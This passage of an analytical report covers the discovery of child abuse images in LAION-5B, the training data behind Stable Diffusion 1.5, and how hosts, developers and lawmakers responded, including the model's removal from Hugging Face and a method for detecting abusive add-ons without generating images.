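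The law may be less clear than he suggests. As 404 Media notes, it also covers "electronically stored data that can be converted into a visual image". A prosecutor could try to apply those words to a model that reliably reproduced a particular abuse image, though they fit much less well if a model has only learned general patterns.

In November 2025, England's High Court held in Getty's copyright case that Stable Diffusion's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are the product of patterns learned in training, according to a passage of the judgment quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. The ruling is weak authority on memorisation, because Getty did not claim that the model stored its photographs. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" because making the weights in Britain would have infringed its rights.

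In December 2025 the same judge let Getty appeal, calling the point "novel and important" in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal concerns the meaning of a phrase in copyright law, so even a win for Getty would not settle whether possessing Stable Diffusion 1.5 could be a crime under laws against child abuse images.

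### What Thiel recommended and how the companies replied

Thiel wanted people who held training sets made from LAION-5B to delete them or get specialist help to clean them. He also wanted developers of new datasets to check pictures against lists of known abuse images. He thought that, ideally, indexes of the whole web would stay in research settings and models the public can use would be trained on more carefully chosen data, according to IT World Canada.

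His most important recommendation for 1.5 was that websites stop distributing, where feasible, models based on it without safety measures. He told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in the models and that 1.5 had become a "toxic" base. Nine days after the report came out, he knew of no platform that had removed such models. Richardson doubted that a full recall was possible, since so many people already had the model on their computers.

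Thiel did not want to end open development. He could do the study only because Stable Diffusion's makers had disclosed their training data, and he suspected that closed models had similar problems that outsiders could not check. These are fair reasons to disclose training data but weaker reasons to release model weights, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can at least add filters later.

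LAION took its datasets down on 19 December, the day before publication. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn an organisation privately first, and Thiel confirmed that he had not contacted LAION. The complaint is reasonable, but one suspicious entry had taken seven months to deal with, so a private warning might not have led to quick action.

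Stability replied that Runway had released 1.5 and that the report was about LAION-5B as a whole. It said it had trained its own models on a filtered subset, and it told The Register it had disagreed with Runway's decision to release 1.5. Runway did release 1.5, but that point did not address version 1.4, which Stability had backed. Both versions used the same selections of LAION-5B, so any abuse images in the data for one were very probably in the data for the other.

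### The cleaned dataset

LAION released a cleaned index, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian centre had supplied about 16 million fingerprints of known or suspected abuse images and their web addresses. LAION compared these and Thiel's fingerprints with those it had computed in early 2023 for its own entries, so it could remove the 2,236 matching links without opening them. It also removed links to private information about children that Human Rights Watch had reported.

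Thiel had worried that cleaning the index would produce a guide to the illegal images, since anyone could compare the old and new versions to see what was missing. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million entries, and a stricter one leaves out about 176 million, including most of the explicit pictures. Researchers have to state their affiliation to get either version.

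This does much of what Thiel had asked for in December, when he said that removing a few thousand links would not be enough. He commended LAION for the improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the models trained on the old data. Re-LAION-5B can make future models safer, and people who hold old copies of the index can use it to clean them. It has no effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights have been fixed since training ended in 2022. Removing the influence of those pictures would have required training a new model and persuading people to give up the old one.

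## The removal from Hugging Face in August 2024 and what stayed available

Runway's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after Thiel asked websites to stop distributing models based on it. Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, counted more than 6 million downloads in one month of summer 2024, the most of any image generator on the site.

### How the page came down

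In May 2024 a Californian policy group contacted Thorn about an essay on the abuse of 1.5 and the role of the websites that hosted it. The writers were David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Dave Willner, a specialist in online safety. Thorn advised them for several months and in August gave them a draft of its case study for Partnership on AI. The case study traced the organisations behind the model and its training data, including Hugging Face, which had helped to fund LAION-5B.

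Harris and Willner asked the companies why the model was still available, and published the replies in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Runway did not reply. Hugging Face's spokesperson said the company did not tolerate CSAM and encouraged people to use a safer variant of Stable Diffusion, but did not explain why it hosted this one. Civitai's spokesperson said the company knew nothing about the training data behind 1.5 and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. That was a poor answer, because the model card named the training data and Stanford and Thorn had already documented the misuse.

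The page disappeared on Thursday 29 August. The next day, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Hugging Face told Harris and Willner that it had not taken the model down. Stability repeated that it had not released 1.5 and added that it did not maintain it. Harris and Willner thought their questions had prompted the removal. Thorn also thought this was likely, but noted that nobody had confirmed it.

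Runway's explanation is accurate but incomplete. The company had last updated the page in August 2023, according to a listing in *stable*, a collection kept by the user aaaaxaaaa. But developers rarely delete a model just because they have stopped maintaining it. CompVis's page for the older version 1.4 was still up in March 2026.

The timing supports Harris and Willner. The removal came within days of Harris's message to Runway. About 36 weeks had passed since the Stanford report, so a removal on a random date in that period would have had roughly a 3% chance of falling in any particular week. But there was other pressure that week. On the Wednesday, French authorities had charged Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, partly over the alleged distribution of child abuse images there, and LAION was about to release its cleaned index. Runway may also have planned to retire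 the model at some point and brought the date forward. Outside pressure probably affected when Runway acted, but the dates don't establish whose pressure it was or whether Runway would have acted without it.

### Broken software and new copies

The removal also caused trouble for people using other models. Hobbyists often share a fine-tune as a single file of weights, without the separate settings that describe how the model's parts fit together. Diffusers, a popular software library for running such models, fetched those settings from Runway's page. After the page was removed, the library could no longer get the settings for anyone who had not already saved a copy. The developer Dhruv Nair posted a fix that pointed the software to another copy of 1.5.

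Many copies of the model were soon available. According to Hugging Face data, one user created a copy on the day of the removal. The copy that became the main replacement was in place by 7 September, and its owner described it as a "legacy deprecated" model. In *Change model repo id*, hysts, a Hugging Face employee, switched a demonstration program from Runway's page to that copy. The first reply to aki0327's *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a post about the dead page on the site's forum, explained where else to find the same files.

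After Thorn reported what appeared to be a copy of LAION-5B on Hugging Face, the company disabled the dataset through its moderation process. But it left up copies of the model, which had been trained partly on LAION-5B. Thorn found no sign that Civitai or GitHub had removed the model either.

### Downloads before and after

The table gives monthly downloads from Hugging Face, first for Runway's page and then for the main replacement.

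| Date | Page | Downloads in the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2024 | Runway's | 5.41 million |
| Late August 2024 | Runway's | over 6 million (Allen's count) |
| January 2025 | Main replacement | 2.98 million |
| April 2025 | Main replacement | 3.77 million |
| November 2025 | Main replacement | 2.36 million |
| March 2026 | Main replacement | 1.51 million |

Hawkins and colleagues likewise recorded more than 3 million monthly downloads in early 2025. So four months after the removal, the replacement was getting about 55% of the downloads Runway's page had in early August. By March 2026 that share had fallen to 28%, and SDXL had overtaken the replacement with 1.78 million downloads, according to Hugging Face's *Image Generation*.

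Download counts don't directly measure how many people use a model, so this fall doesn't show that millions of people gave it up. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, explains that automated systems and repeated requests inflate the counts, while a large company may download a model once and run it for years. Some of the initial fall probably came from programs that kept requesting Runway's dead page. The later fall probably has more to do with newer models.

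Monthly download counts can also jump for no obvious reason. The same account hosts a related model for filling in parts of a picture, whose monthly downloads rose from 559,000 in January 2025 to 3.31 million in April, then fell to 476,000 in November. Committed offenders hardly affect these totals, since they need to download the file only once and can get it from each other.

### What hosting companies promised

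Four months before the removal, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, another non-profit, launched a set of voluntary commitments called Safety by Design. Companies that sign agree to make their models less able to produce CSAM, to detect any that people still produce, and to limit the spread of models that produce it. Ten companies signed at the launch, including Civitai, Stability, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Hugging Face helped write the accompanying paper, but Thorn does not list it as a signatory. Runway is not listed as a signatory or as a contributor to the paper.

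Thorn describes a consensus among several leading technology companies and child safety groups that websites hosting models should at least temporarily remove any model capable of producing CSAM until it has safeguards. It says Stable Diffusion 1.5 is such a model. Harris and Willner also want hosts to refuse models trained on CSAM unless the developers have rebuilt them without it.

Civitai had therefore signed up to principles that, on Thorn's reading, called for it to withdraw 1.5, and four months later it declined to. It did more about models built specifically for abuse. Hawkins and colleagues cite a progress report in which Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload such models and was removing five to ten a month. This work is useful, though the figures are self-reported. A business like Civitai can also give up a few hundred abusive uploads more easily than the base model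 that thousands of its other models depend on.

Thorn relies on published progress reports to hold companies to their promises, and hopes that standards bodies will make outside audits possible. It has heard that some companies fail to act because they don't know which models are affected or lack the technology to detect CSAM at scale, and that businesses that make money by offering models have little financial reason to remove them. Thorn also sees no agreement among hobbyists that AI-generated CSAM is harmful.

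### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Until 2025 Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them, as long as the example images on the site were not suggestive. In May 2025 it banned models of real people altogether because pressure from payment processors threatened its income. Researchers and journalists had long documented the problem, but their work had not led to a ban.

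Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models, and users spent that time saving them. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under nondescript names, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The reporter found them with help from Wagner and Cetinic, whose data showed that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models. About a tenth of the deleted models were therefore on Hugging Face. The archiving group had hundreds of members, and more uploads were coming. The models were built on various base models, not only Stable Diffusion 1.5.

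Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. 404 Media found nothing in the site's rules that explicitly forbids a model of a real person. Hawkins and colleagues point to a ban on content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented", and think that every such model they found on the site probably broke it. Their reading seems better, because the policy covers models as well as pictures, and a model trained to reproduce one woman's face represents her. But Hugging Face enforces the ban mainly when someone complains, so it does little against uploads with disguised names.

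### Laws on images and laws on models

When Harris and Willner wrote their essay, companies faced no legal penalty for ignoring the Safety by Design commitments. Most legislation dealt with pictures or with the duties of websites. Hawkins and colleagues reviewed the position in early 2025:

- Britain's Online Safety Act prohibited sharing deepfakes but not making them, and the government had said it intended to criminalise making sexually explicit ones.
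- Several US states had laws on AI-generated NCII, but no federal law prohibited generating it.
- The European Union's AI Act required providers to mark synthetic media so that others could identify it, and its Digital Services Act required procedures for reporting and removing content.

They found few attempts anywhere to restrict the models themselves. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made publishing NCII a federal crime, including images made with AI, and required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it did not regulate the models that produce them.

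In February 2025, Britain's Home Office proposed making it an offence to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence would cover a fine-tune built for abuse, but it would be hard to apply to 1.5, which its makers designed as a general image generator, even if offenders find it useful. A law covering every model capable of producing CSAM would include 1.5, but also many other open models, since fine-tuning can undo filtering.

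### Checking an add-on without making a picture

Any rule against specialised models requires a way to recognise them. A tester would normally ask the model for the prohibited pictures and check the output, but even attempting to generate CSAM is illegal in the United States and several other countries. Researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn developed an alternative called Gaussian probing (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation without Generation*).

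The tester attaches a LoRA to its base model, gives the model random noise and no caption, and starts the usual noise-removal process. At each step the software records activations, the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to its prediction. It never converts the result into a picture. In the simplest version, it averages the activations over all the steps and all the samples of noise:

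$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

Δ is the LoRA, ν_j is one of m noise samples, T is the number of steps, and H^(t) stands for the activations at step t. Φ is a list of numbers that describes how the network behaves with that LoRA attached. The researchers train a simple classifier on the lists for LoRAs they have already labelled as harmless, pornographic or abusive.

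Classifying a LoRA directly from its weights is simpler than Gaussian probing but easier to fool. Pornographic LoRAs on Civitai tended to change the base model more than harmless ones did, so a classifier could score well just by measuring the size of the change. The researchers tested this by rescaling the LoRAs to remove the difference. They measured accuracy as the probability that a classifier ranks a random pornographic LoRA above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. After rescaling, the weight-based classifier fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while Gaussian probing rose from 0.92 to 0.94.

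For the main test, the team had access to LoRAs specialised for CSAM through authorised organisations, but never possessed them. It compared these with about 1,000 others from Civitai. Gaussian probing identified all 18 of the abusive LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for Flux. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless LoRAs for the first two models and about 4% for Flux. It also flagged roughly 2 to 4% of the pornographic LoRAs, although some of those may have been trained on abuse images.

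These results are very good, but the samples are small. Even if the 18 LoRAs for 1.5 were chosen at random, a perfect score would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 15%, at the 95% confidence level. For Flux, with 74 LoRAs, the limit is about 4%.

False alarms would be a bigger problem on a large website. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 uploads are abusive, and that the method catches all of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so about ten out of eleven flags would be wrong. The method could still save moderators a lot of work, since they would examine about 1,100 uploads instead of 100,000, but a website should not delete models or report users based on a flag alone.

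Gaussian probing also targets only LoRAs trained directly on abuse material. It does not cover harmful combinations of add-ons or merged models, and the researchers leave base models to future work. They tested only one way of disguising a LoRA, and offenders will presumably try others. The method could therefore help Civitai or Hugging Face screen new add-ons for 1.5, but it cannot settle whether they should host 1.5 itself.

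### The case for and against withdrawal

Thorn's argument for withdrawing 1.5 applies even if withdrawal stops no offenders. Abuse images helped set the model's weights, so they influence, however slightly, everything it produces. Harris and Willner conclude that even harmless use revictimises the children in those images. This may not persuade someone who thinks the influence is too slight to matter, but the victims never agreed to any of it, and a company that profits from hosting the model is badly placed to tell them the influence is negligible.

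The practical argument for removal is that it makes the model harder to get and ends the distribution its publisher endorsed. A dead link may deter someone with a passing interest, but it was a small obstacle here because the forum directed people to a copy. Thorn's own evidence suggests that Runway's page mattered little to committed offenders, who mostly used versions of 1.5 further trained on pornography. A full fine-tune contains a complete set of weights, so it works whether or not the original is online.

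However, withdrawal inconveniences people who have done nothing wrong. Artists lose the base model for their add-ons, and researchers need the exact weights to repeat earlier experiments. Child safety researchers need them too, since Suriyakumar and colleagues tested their method on 1.5. Thorn would allow a version rebuilt without the abuse images, but it would have different weights, and existing add-ons might not work properly with it. Hosts could give researchers access on application, as LAION does with its cleaned index, but artists would still have to move to another model.

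Removal would probably achieve more if the large hosts acted together and also removed copies and derivatives. Civitai's ban on models of real people is the closest test of this. When 404 Media looked, most of the deleted models had not appeared on Hugging Face, even though hundreds of people were working to save them. This suggests that a broad ban can make such models harder to find. Runway's removal was less likely to do that because it covered a single page for a file that many people already had, and Hugging Face allowed others to upload the same file again.
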